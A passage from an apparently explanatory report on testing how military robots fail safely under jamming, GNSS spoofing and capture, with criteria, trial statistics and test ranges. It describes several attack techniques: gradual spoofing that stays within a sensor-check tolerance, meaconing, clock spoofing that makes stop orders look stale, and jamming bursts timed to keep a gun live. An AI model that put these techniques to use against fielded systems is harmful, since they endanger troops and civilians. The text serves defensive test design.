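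Changes in voltage or temperature can also cause false erasures. NIST's 2009 draft let makers of Level 4 modules choose between having the module erase its secrets when either left its normal range and passing tests to show that such changes couldn't compromise it. According to AMD's guide to the final standard, Level 3 modules have this choice between protective features and testing, while Level 4 modules should have the features. Sudden surges of current to a legged robot's motors can briefly lower the voltage elsewhere. If the module erases its keys whenever that happens, the robot might lose them while climbing stairs. Testers should therefore run the module inside a moving robot as well as on a bench. NIST added guidance on environmental testing on 20 November 2026.

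### The RQ-170 in Iran

The RQ-170 Sentinel is a stealthy, unarmed American spy drone. In late 2011, American operators lost control of one over western Afghanistan, according to the NATO-led force there (ABC News, *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran*, 2011). Iran announced on 4 December that it had the aircraft and soon showed it on television, scuffed but intact (Government Executive, *Officials*, 2011). President Obama confirmed that the United States had asked for it back, and Iran refused (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Return to Sender*).

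The cause is still in dispute. In *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* (The Christian Science Monitor), an unnamed Iranian engineer said that specialists had jammed the drone's communications and fed it false positions, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction. One of their main reasons, according to Dawn (2011), was that the drone should have flown home automatically after losing its data link. This is weak evidence against the engineer's story, because a drone with a false position might fly to the wrong place while trying to go home.

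But Iran's Fars news agency also reported that the drone had suffered a mechanical problem (UPI, *Iran says it cracked U.S. drone data*, 2012), which is hard to reconcile with a hijacking. A former intelligence official told Fox News that a CIA review couldn't reproduce the malfunction, according to the newspaper Iran Times. A malfunction seems somewhat more likely than a hijacking, but the public evidence doesn't settle it.

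Iran's claims about the data are even harder to check. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, described repairs to the drone in California and a flight over Osama bin Laden's hideout. According to Iran Times, he also said Iran had "recovered part of the data that had been erased". The Aviationist (2012), a military aviation site, replied that magazine photographs already showed modifications to the aircraft, so his account of the repairs proved little. It said the drone had probably erased its memory automatically after losing contact.

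In December 2012, Hajizadeh claimed that Iran had decoded all the data and found no missions over its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press (2012). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012) reported that American officials had earlier confirmed the drone was monitoring those facilities. East Idaho News' *Iran Says It Has Recovered Data from Captured US Drone* described footage that Iranian television later broadcast and attributed to the drone. If the footage came from the aircraft's own storage, any erasure was incomplete. Hajizadeh's mention of erased data is mild evidence that the drone erased some data.

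Even a perfect erasure would have left Iran with the drone's airframe and sensors. An outside expert in the Los Angeles Times' *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets* had expected the drone to have a self-destruct mechanism, but if it had one, the mechanism didn't destroy the aircraft. American officials considered an air strike or a raid to destroy the drone, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*.

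Iran Times put the loss of contact on 29 November, five days before Iran's announcement, so a robot may lie undiscovered for days with nobody able to send it an order. Its software therefore has to determine when to erase its data. It shouldn't erase the navigation data as soon as the link fails, because the robot needs that data to get home. A good test would cut the link, let the aircraft come down in the wrong place and then check what data specialists could read.

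### Keys shared between robots

Zeroization, or erasing a captured robot's keys, protects a unit only if the enemy can't get the same keys elsewhere. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that several Unitree models, including the G1 and the larger H1 humanoid, used encryption keys hard-coded in their software, and that a researcher had already published the keys. Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, also found static keys in the G1. If one robot erases such a key, every other robot still has it. Unitree said on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes.

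Mayoral-Vilches also found that the G1 sent audio, video and location data to outside servers without its users' explicit consent. A robot can't erase copies it has already sent, so an army should find out where its robots' data goes before relying on zeroization.

Giving each robot its own keys limits the damage when erasure fails. If 40 patrol robots share a key and the enemy captures one robot, soldiers have to load a new key into the other 39, which would take one soldier more than three hours at five minutes each. With individual keys, the unit only has to remove the captured robot from the network's list of accepted robots. A tester can time this by leaving one robot's keys intact, reporting it captured, and trying to join the network with those keys every few seconds until the other radios reject them.

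## Writing a pass criterion that can be tested

A tester can't check an army's requirement that a robot stop, lock its gun and erase its keys under attack until someone specifies how quickly and reliably it must do so, and under which attacks. American programmes start from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The directive covers armed robots, including those that an operator drives by remote control, but not unarmed ones. It therefore applies to the patrol robot, which has a gun, but not to an unarmed stretcher robot, even one that could crush someone.

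### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department defines a failure as an "actual or perceived" loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as designed. Its list of causes includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyberattack, as well as coding errors and human mistakes. A manufacturer therefore can't excuse a stray shot by blaming enemy jamming. The word "perceived" also covers cases where an operator abandons a working robot because he wrongly believes it has broken down.

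This definition is so broad that it covers both sitting down safely and firing into a crowd, which differ in their consequences. Programmes must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and the department explains this duty in terms of unintended engagements. A robot that kills someone by running them over has not used its weapon, so the requirement to prevent that has to come mainly from MIL-STD-882E, the safety standard with the severity categories, which the directive also invokes.

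The directive's one rule about behaviour during a failure is that a weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Suppose the operator lets the patrol robot fire at drones over one field for ten minutes, and jamming then cuts off its radio and satellite navigation. The robot can't get further input, so if it can no longer determine whether it is in the field, it has to stop engaging. The rule doesn't set a deadline for stopping or cover what the legs should do next. It also gives little protection against spoofing, because a robot with a false position may leave the field without detecting it.

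The directive's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not as seeking "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A criterion that listed only forbidden acts would pass Robot C, which sat down in all 100 jammed runs and so would never shoot the wrong person. Under the directive's wording, the robot fails because it would never meet a mission objective, unless the mission allows it to give up whenever someone jams it.

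The clause still allows a robot to sit down under a severe attack, but it requires the army to decide how much work the robot must do under how much interference. The directive gives no figure for this or for "acceptable levels" of risk. A single number would suit few of the weapons it covers, since a ship's defensive gun and a robot on a city street endanger different people. Each programme therefore needs its own numbers.

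### The overdue revision

The directive may be about to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December. It could have issued one without publicity, but testers outside the department still have to work from the 2023 text.

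The memorandum could lead the new version to favour robots that keep going under attack over robots that make a controlled stop. It orders agencies to ensure that no adversary can "disable or degrade" an AI system that American troops depend on. Taken literally, this rules out a robot that sits down when someone jams it, because the jammer has disabled it. The memorandum also defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance, even outside the intended conditions, with no mention of failing safely. But it also asks for systems that people can monitor and correct, and an update that stressed this demand would leave room for a controlled stop.

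In a letter about the update, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether anyone had analyzed the risks to American troops enough to meet a 90-day deadline. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

Congress may put parts of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, set testing criteria and require fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, though manual control won't help an operator whose radio is jammed. The draft's plan for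 a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses is more promising, because testers could compare their results with what happens in the field.

### Who sets the criteria and who checks them

Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and of metrics for developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for realistic operational tests and judges whether the weapons the office oversees have met them.

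A weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input usually needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the army issues it. The main exceptions are certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The patrol robot would need this approval if it could choose its own targets while it had permission to fire. If an operator selected every target, the robot would still need testing but not the senior review.

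The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101), which the Director's office issued in December 2024, gives more detailed procedures. Testers must base the scope of their work on risk. For the patrol robot, this would mean many more trials of the gun lock than of path following. Testers must also link real equipment with simulation so that they can explore failures and degraded states safely. For example, a real patrol robot could walk across an empty range while a computer fed its cameras images of a simulated crowd.

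Test organisations must also support monitoring of systems already in service. The manual's examples include automatic disengagement and the ability to revert to an earlier software version or a safer mode. These come close to requiring a controlled failure, but they are only examples, with no time limit or pass mark. The manual's metrics for a model include accuracy, precision (the share of the model's positive identifications that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds). A tester could report all three for the patrol robot's camera without recording what the robot did after a mistake.

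The office that issued the manual has since lost much of its capacity. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate draft would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. A smaller office would probably struggle to do that thoroughly.

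In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies and made 13 recommendations. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a later watchdog report in which officials said that weapons and other projects with AI didn't always closely follow the department's own guidelines. With few people to check compliance, a criterion with a number and a time limit is much easier to enforce than a vague one, which is likely to go unchallenged.

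Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, whose version of 13 November 2024 sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares this with the American "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Oversight suggests that someone is watching while the robot works. Judgement could come earlier, when a commander decides where and when to release the robot, and Just Security notes that the American standard doesn't require an operator to be in constant control. Read strictly, the British phrase would therefore require the patrol robot's gun to lock whenever its radio link failed, while the American phrase might allow the robot to keep firing within limits set beforehand. Neither phrase gives a number to test against, so the tester has to choose one.

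### Walking robots and reinforcement learning

Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "person" or "vehicle". It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI", which leaves a large gap for anyone testing a legged robot. The Department of Defense plans to update the manual when test procedures for these types of AI mature.

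Engineers often train walking controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score called a reward. A simulated robot takes millions of steps, gaining points for staying upright at the commanded speed and losing them for falling. If the patrol robot's legs use such a controller, the manual covers the camera software that might mistake a medic for a gunman, but not the walking software that might keep the robot running at 3 metres per second. The manual's exclusion of generative AI probably also applies to the Phantom MK-1's large language model.

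The manual's methods don't transfer easily to a walking controller. For a camera model, the tester holds back a set of pictures that the developer has never seen and counts the right answers. A walking controller rarely has one right answer at a given instant, and each step changes the conditions for the next, so the tester has to run whole movements, such as a stop on wet grass after a shove. If the tests use the same simulator as the training, they will repeat its mistakes about friction or motor strength, so at least some trials need a different simulator or real ground.

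The exclusion doesn't exempt walking robots from testing, because Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic developmental and operational tests of every armed robot it covers. The safest approach is to base the criterion on what the robot does. A tester can measure whether the robot slows to 1 metre per second within five seconds without knowing how its controller learned to walk.

### Six parts of a criterion for the patrol robot

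A testable criterion should specify the event that starts the timing, the condition the robot must reach, the time limit, what the robot must never do in the meantime, how much useful work it must still do, and how sure the tester must be. The next table shows an example for a patrol robot whose control radio is jammed, using invented figures.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The tester blocks the operator's messages for 2 seconds in total within any 10 |
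| Required end state | Seated off the road with leg motors off and gun locked, until an operator releases it |
| Time limit | From the trigger: gun locked within 0.2 seconds, speed down to 1 metre per second within 5, seated within 30 unless the link returns |
| Forbidden acts | A firing signal reaches the gun after it should have locked; the robot exceeds 1 metre per second after the first 5 seconds without a link; the gun unlocks without a fresh order |
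| Minimum remaining function | Finishes at least 70 per cent of patrols in which no interruption lasts longer than 20 seconds |
| Confidence level | 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 jammed patrols include a forbidden act |

The trigger is an action by the tester. If the requirement began "when the robot detects jamming", a robot that never detected any would never break it. The requirement counts the blocked seconds over a ten-second period so that an enemy can't keep the gun live with rapid bursts of jamming that each last less than two seconds.

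The end state has to last. A robot hasn't met the requirement if it sits down but stands up again a minute later when a stray message reaches it. The tester should leave the jammer on for an hour, switch it off, and check that the gun stays locked until the operator sends a new order.

Locking the gun and sitting down need separate time limits. With a single limit of 30 seconds for everything, the gun could stay live for the first 29. But the robot shouldn't sit down immediately, because it must finish most patrols despite interruptions of up to 20 seconds. In a sensible design, the robot locks the gun as soon as the link drops, walks on slowly for a while and sits down only if the link stays dead.

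To detect forbidden acts, the tester needs instruments that don't rely on the robot's own logs. A sensor on the firing circuit of an unloaded gun can show whether a firing signal got through, and cameras beside the range can measure the robot's speed. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague to list as a forbidden act, since the army and the manufacturer would argue about its meaning after an incident.

Other attacks need their own versions of the table. For a false navigation signal, the clock could start when the tester's signal has shifted the robot's apparent position by 20 metres. The end state might also differ, because a robot with the wrong position can't be relied on to sit down off the road.

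### Absolute conditions and graded scores

Avoiding each forbidden act is an absolute condition, so a robot that commits one even once fails, however many patrols it completes. The share of patrols completed is a graded score, which the army can weigh against price, weight or battery life. A tester should check the absolute conditions first and calculate a score only for robots that meet them all. Completed patrols could offset a runaway in the weighted average, but this order prevents that.

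A time limit can belong to either group. The limit for locking the gun should be absolute, because a gun that locks late could fire when nobody has permission to use it. If the robot sits down one second late on an empty field, the fault is minor, and the army could accept it in one run out of twenty.

The list of absolute conditions should be short. If every minor error fails the robot, no robot will pass, and officials will get used to granting waivers. The test plan also has to specify beforehand which runs don't count. A run in which the jammer broke down is worthless, but if the manufacturer can decide afterwards which runs to exclude, it may blame a runaway robot on a jammer fault.

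Graded scores are uncertain too. If a robot finishes 70 of 100 test patrols, its long-run completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 78 per cent. A programme that needs a long-run rate of 70 per cent should require a higher test score or more patrols.

### How many clean trials are enough

An absolute ban doesn't prove that the forbidden act never happens. A clean test record can only put a limit on how often it happens. Let *p* be the probability of a forbidden act in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through *n* of them without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value that solves:

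(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If *p* were higher than this bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The last column of the next table assumes that trials run day and night and take ten minutes each.

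| Upper bound on forbidden acts | Clean trials needed | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 21 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 208 days |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 57 years |

The Siemens humanoid came to a stable stand in all twelve of its lost-communication trials. By this calculation, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent. Under MIL-STD-882E, however, a Catastrophic hazard drops from Serious to Medium risk only when its probability falls below one in a million. Showing that by walking robots around a range would take 57 years, which is impractical.

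Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials than lowering the permitted failure rate. Going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence increases the test for a 1 per cent failure rate from 299 trials to 459, while reducing the permitted rate to one in 1,000 multiplies the trials by ten. For a graded requirement, the tester can also allow for a few misses. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the robot sits down on time in at least 95 per cent of runs takes 59 trials with none late, or 93 with one late. The army has to choose between these plans before testing starts, because adding 34 trials after seeing a failure would give the robot a second chance to pass.

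The test is also hard for manufacturers to pass. A robot that commits a forbidden act once in 1,000 patrols is ten times better than the 1 per cent limit, but has a 26 per cent chance of failing a 299-trial test. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 5,800. Manufacturers who fail will want to try again, and retesting is the easiest way to abuse the statistics. A robot with a true rate of 5 per cent has just under a 5 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without a forbidden act. If its manufacturer can repeat the test ten times and submit the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 39 per cent. The tester therefore has to count every attempt, and start again from zero only after a real change to the robot.

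### An enemy who chooses the conditions

These calculations assume that every trial is independent and has the same probability of a forbidden act. That may be close enough to true when the hazards are mud, wind and ordinary radio noise, but it isn't true of an attack, because an enemy looks for a condition that makes the robot fail and then uses it again. Gallego warned that foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents in systems that the Pentagon fields too quickly.

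Against such an enemy, a clean test record puts an upper limit on the share of conditions that are dangerous, which is different from the rate of failure in the field. The ten test conditions in the earlier example gave about 9.8 million combinations. Suppose the robot always responds the same way to each combination. If testers pick 299 at random and see no forbidden act, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the combinations are dangerous, but that could still be almost 98,000. Even after 3 million clean trials, nine dangerous combinations could remain, and any one of them could make every robot with the same software fail.

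If the robot's software always gives the same output for the same input, a tester on the range also learns no more from 299 identical trials than from one. The trials have to vary, and the army should state its limit for the worst known condition, not the average. If smoke combined with jamming gives the robot the most trouble, all 299 trials could take place under both.

Someone also has to search for the worst condition. An opposing team can do this by changing its tactics after each run, and automated methods such as fuzz testing can help with the software. The manual's rule of keeping some test data from the developer is useful here, because a manufacturer who knows the attacks in advance can tune the robot to withstand those particular attacks. If the team finds nothing, the result shows that people with a certain amount of time, equipment and knowledge of the robot failed to break it,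 but it doesn't yield a probability. The test report should therefore record the team's time, equipment and knowledge.

### Hazard analysis and assurance cases

Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. For the patrol robot, the harm might be a shot fired after the radio link has failed. This requires both a command to fire and an open lock. The lock could be open because a switch has stuck, because the learned software can open it, or because an attacker is replaying the operator's old messages to make the link seem active. An analyst can list these causes without estimating how often an enemy will use them. Each cause then leads to a design change or a test.

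The analysis can also make rare events practical to test. In the earlier example, an external lock reduced mistaken shots to one in 10 million patrols, a rate no army could test directly. That figure depends on the software giving only one wrong order in 1,000 patrols, which would be unwise to rely on because an enemy may find a way to cause the order every time. If the probability of a wrong order is set to 1, the rate left to test is the lock's own failure rate of one in 10,000.

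To support that figure, a tester needs 29,956 operations of the lock without a failure. This would take 208 days with whole patrols, but a little over eight hours on a test bench that opened and closed the lock once a second. Independence is also easier to defend for two switches on a bench than for a learned controller in a street, because switches fail mostly through wear, dirt and bad manufacture. The tester would have to use several locks, test them in cold and mud, and show separately that no attack on the robot's computer can hold the switches closed.

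An assurance case puts such pieces together. It is a written argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it and states the assumptions in between. The main claim for the patrol robot could be that, after its radio link fails, the gun fires in fewer than one attacked patrol in 10,000. Under that claim would come three smaller ones:

- The gun can't fire unless both switches are closed, which the tester has checked in all four combinations.
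- Both switches open within 0.2 seconds of the trigger, as the bench trials showed.
- Nothing on the learned software's computer can close the switches, which engineers have confirmed by tracing the wiring and sending false commands.

Writing the argument down shows what is missing. The second claim needs a link detector that replayed messages can't fool. The third assumes that nobody has opened the case and rewired the gun, so it depends on the tamper tests. A reviewer who doubts one of these points can ask for more evidence about it without asking for every trial to be repeated.

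An assurance case can also make a system seem safer than it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Hazard analysis is similarly limited, because analysts can list only the causes they think of. An independent reviewer should therefore try to disprove the case, and the opposing team should be free to attack its assumptions on the range.

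A software update weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. The Department of Defense requires tests after each change to confirm that critical safety features still work, and further tests of any new operating state if the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation asks for them. If the update retrains the patrol robot's walking controller, its 299 clean patrols count for little, because the robot completed them with the old controller. The bench results for the lock still count if the update doesn't affect the lock.

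## Tests under jamming and false signals

Timing for the patrol robot's pass criterion starts when a tester blocks the operator's messages. The tester therefore needs a lawful way to interfere with the robot at a known strength and in the same way on every run. The tests also have to cover more than the radio link, because an enemy can attack the robot's positioning, clock and sensors too.

### What a robot loses

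The operator's link carries orders to the robot and video back. A jammer disrupts the receivers closest to it, so one near the robot may block the orders while the video still reaches the operator, who sees a normal picture and doesn't realise that the stop button no longer works. A tester should block each direction separately as well as both together.

Satellite navigation is easy to jam because its signals are so weak, around 10⁻¹⁶ watts when they reach the robot. The satellites also supply the time. A robot might reject any order more than 30 seconds old so that an enemy can't replay earlier ones. If a false satellite signal moves its clock forward by five minutes, every genuine order looks five minutes old, and the robot ignores the stop command even though its radio works. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a second or two a day, so the robot could use one to reject a five-minute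 jump.

A laser can wash out a camera's picture. This is more dangerous if the software keeps using the last good frame, because the robot may then walk through a street that was empty ten seconds ago but may not be now.

### Why false signals are harder to fail safely under

A robot begins a controlled stop only when it detects a problem, and it may never detect one if a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a plausible position. Heise's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic* describes a variant of spoofing called meaconing, in which an attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them after a delay. The rebroadcast signals are harder to recognise than forged ones because their content is authentic, so a check for forged content may pass them.

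Comparing sensors helps, but every comparison needs a tolerance. Suppose the patrol robot checks its satellite position against its step count, which can be wrong by 2 per cent of the distance walked. After 500 metres it has to accept a difference of 10 metres, or it would raise false alarms on ordinary patrols. A sudden shift of 200 metres exceeds that tolerance, but a shift that grows by 1 metre for every 100 metres walked always stays within it. After 500 metres the robot could be 5 metres off, on the wrong side of a narrow street. A tester who tries only sudden shifts will therefore overestimate how well the check works.

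The criterion suggested earlier for false navigation signals, which starts the clock once the apparent position has moved by 20 metres, also works poorly for gradual shifts. At this rate, the robot would travel 2 kilometres before the clock started. Aviation engineers use a better measure called integrity. The receiver continuously estimates how large its error could be, and the tester compares this estimate with the true error. If the robot reports that it is within 3 metres of its stated position but is 15 metres away, it is giving misleading information. For an armed robot, the forbidden acts could include doing this while the gun is unlocked.

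*IEEE Working Group for Resilient User Equipment* (Savage, 2024) describes a draft receiver standard with cumulative levels of resilience, based largely on a framework from the US Department of Homeland Security. At the framework's second level, a receiver must exclude compromised sources, but its error may still grow without limit during an attack. The third level requires the error to stay bounded. A robot with a second-level receiver therefore needs its own rule for when to stop relying on the receiver's position estimate.

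MITRE (2019), a research organisation that works for the US government, expects a resilient receiver to report anomalies, reject false signals, keep operating through the threat and return to its last good state. Returning to the last good state is sensible for a receiver but not for a whole robot, because the robot's gun may have been unlocked in that state.

### Creating interference lawfully

Most countries forbid jamming radio signals outdoors without special permission, because it can interfere with aircraft and emergency services. Department of Defense Manual 5000.99, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), gives the example of an airborne test that degrades satellite navigation for nearby airliners. Testers therefore do much of their work indoors.

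| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software responds across thousands of conditions | Effects that the simulator's builders left out |
| Signals fed in by cable | Exactly repeatable responses of a real receiver | How the antenna and the robot's body affect reception |
| Shielded chamber | How the complete robot receives real radio waves | A long patrol, or reflections from hills and buildings |
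| Licensed open-air range | Behaviour on real ground at realistic distances | Rare failures, because time and permitted power are limited |

Cable tests can mislead in two ways. If the generator feeds the receiver a walking route while the robot stands on a bench, the satellite position moves but the step count doesn't. A good robot will detect the mismatch and stop, and the tester may credit it with detecting an attack it would have missed outdoors. Testers can avoid this by walking the robot on a treadmill or feeding it false leg-sensor data that matches the route. A simple cable connection also bypasses the antennas, which some receivers combine to suppress interference from one direction. Slides from the European Space Agency (ESA) show such processing suppressing 55 decibels of jamming, a factor of about 300,000.

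The best-known open-air event is Jammertest, which Norwegian authorities hold every year at Andøya, in the Arctic. *Jammertest* (Gerrard, Solend and colleagues, 2026) calls it the world's largest open test of satellite navigation under interference. GIM International's *Jammertest returns to Andøya for large-scale GNSS resilience trials* lists four test areas, including a working airport. Mountains to the east contain the signals, according to ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*, and the attacks range from one handheld jammer to transmitters in several places at once. The event's head, Tomas Levin, wants every receiver "knocked out at some point during the campaign". This makes the event unusually useful for studying failure, since a test doesn't show how a receiver fails if the receiver keeps working throughout.

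ESA's *Testnor GNSS Interference Service*, a two-year project that began in September 2026, will record the interference at Jammertest because well-documented recordings are hard to obtain. A laboratory could then replay the same attack after every software update, with some of the realism of an outdoor test.

For early tests, the US Department of Defense recommends surrogate platforms, which are cheaper or better-understood machines that carry the same software. Testers could run the patrol robot's navigation software on a wheeled cart and measure how quickly the software detects a false signal. The cart can't fall over, so the test wouldn't show whether the robot's legs stop safely.

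### A test sequence

Testers raise the strength of interference in steps to find out when a robot fails and in what order it loses its functions. Interference that starts at full strength shows only whether it fails. Jammertest's published plan (2022) raises the power from 2 nanowatts to 20 watts and then lowers it again, in steps of 2 decibels every ten seconds. Each step up increases the power by 58 per cent, and the full test takes just under 17 minutes.

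The jam-to-signal ratio, which is the jamming power divided by the satellite signal's power at the robot's receiver, is more informative than the jammer's power. If the satellite signal arrives at 10⁻¹⁶ watts and the jamming at 10⁻¹² watts, the ratio is 10,000, or 40 decibels. In open ground, halving the distance to a jammer quadruples its power at the receiver. So if the robot loses its position 1 kilometre from a jammer, a jammer a quarter as powerful should have the same effect at 500 metres. Hills and walls make the real distances less predictable.

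Lowering the jamming power matters as much as raising it, because a receiver already following a signal can often keep it through jamming that would prevent it from finding the signal again. Suppose the patrol robot loses its position at 40 decibels as the power rises and regains it only at 28 as the power falls. A test that only raised the power would miss this 12-decibel gap, which corresponds to a fourfold difference in distance. A robot that lost its position 500 metres from the jammer would have to get 2 kilometres away to recover it.

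The next table gives a possible sequence for the patrol robot, with its gun unloaded.

| Stage | What the tester does | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Runs a patrol without interference | Speed, position error, radio delay, false alarms |
| Ramp | Raises the jamming in steps, then lowers it | Jam-to-signal ratio at which each function fails and returns |
| Hold | Keeps the jamming at full strength for an hour | Time taken to lock the gun, slow and sit, and any later movement |
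| Pulses | Varies the length of the bursts and gaps | Stops and restarts, and seconds with the gun wrongly unlocked |
| False signals | Shifts position and time, first suddenly and then gradually | True error, the error the robot reports, time to detection |
| Combination | Adds smoke, a shove or a weak battery | The same measurements, plus falls and collisions |
| Removal | Ends all interference at once | Time to recover each function, and anything the robot does without a fresh order |

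The combination stage should include jamming followed by a false signal, because a jammed receiver can lose the genuine signal and may then accept a false one when it searches again. In some runs, testers should also turn on the jammer before the robot, because a robot that has not had a position that day may behave differently from one that has just lost it.

Moran (2023), in *Resilience Evaluation for Timing Systems*, asks how an evaluator can tell that equipment has detected a threat and responded appropriately, and how long this takes. For a robot, the tester needs both the software's logs and a record made from outside the robot. If the robot sits down four seconds after the jamming starts, the logs may show that it detected the jamming or that it tripped.

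Interference can also disable the tester's instruments. A satellite receiver used to track the robot's true position will fail along with the robot's own receiver, so the range needs cameras or laser trackers, and clocks that don't depend on satellites. The emergency stop can't rely on a jammed radio link either. A strong fence is a crude but useful backup if the stop fails.

Jammertest's 2022 plan started a new ramp every half hour. At that pace, the 299 clean runs needed to support a limit of 1 per cent would take about 150 hours, or more than 37 four-hour mornings. Ten robots could share each transmission, but they would be exposed to much the same conditions, so their results wouldn't be fully independent. An army would probably do most of its runs indoors and use the range to check whether the indoor results hold there.

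### What American policy requires

Manual 5000.99 took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to most American military systems, with or without a crew. It distinguishes three kinds of conditions: contested, where an enemy attacks the signals; congested, where other users crowd the frequencies; and constrained, where rules or tactics limit transmissions. A robot may lose its link in any of them. On a crowded frequency, radios on the robot's own side can have the same effect as a jammer, so a test with one robot on an empty range is too easy.

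The Department of Defense requires both cooperative and adversarial tests. In a cooperative test, the testers and the system's owner agree on specific conditions and try to defeat the protections. In an adversarial test, an opposing team attacks while a unit carries out its mission. The team must represent both the enemy's most likely course of action and the most dangerous one. For the patrol robot, the most likely might be a cheap jammer in a building, and the most dangerous might be a false signal that leads the robot into an ambush.

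The reports must include the jam-to-signal ratio, how long the attack takes to have an effect, and how long the system takes to activate the right protection and to recover. They must also cover any harm the defensive actions do to operations, which would include a robot sitting down and blocking a supply route. These are good measurements, but they don't distinguish a graceful failure from a catastrophic one. For example, jamming might take effect after 4 seconds and the robot might recover after 90, but the reporting list has no separate entry for whether it sat still or kept moving in the 86 seconds between.

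The manual gives test teams a way to fill this gap. They must identify weak or missing requirements early and assess whether testers can evaluate them "with statistical confidence". A team could use this duty to insist on a limit for runaways before the army signs the contract.

The US Department of Defense's guidebook for autonomous systems describes adversarial testing as a cycle that testers repeat with different attacks as they learn more about the system. It recommends simulated opponents controlled by AI, and checks on each layer of defence. On the patrol robot, a tester could switch off the receiver's own spoofing detector and see whether the step count still exposes the false position. If both layers stay on, the detector may hide a fault in the step-count check.

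The department acknowledges that testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong, and that repeated attacks wear out the equipment. Wear is a particular problem for legged robots. After fifty hard stops, a fall may be caused by a loose joint rather than the jamming, so the test team needs spare robots and a record of each one's falls. The guidebook also recommends that opposing teams keep attacking systems after the army has issued them, because many serious failures are very rare.

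### The AUKUS trial in South Australia

The most relevant official trial was Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), held under AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Olivia Savage (2024), of the defence publisher Janes, reported that it ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area. Britain supplied two six-wheeled Viking robots, and the United States supplied a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with autonomy software developed by the US Army.

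The vehicles represented missile launchers and other robots on long-range strike missions but carried no weapons. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers aimed at their optical sensors, and interference with their positioning and timing. This was a sensible design because the other two countries had supplied the vehicles, so the Australians had less reason to be lenient.

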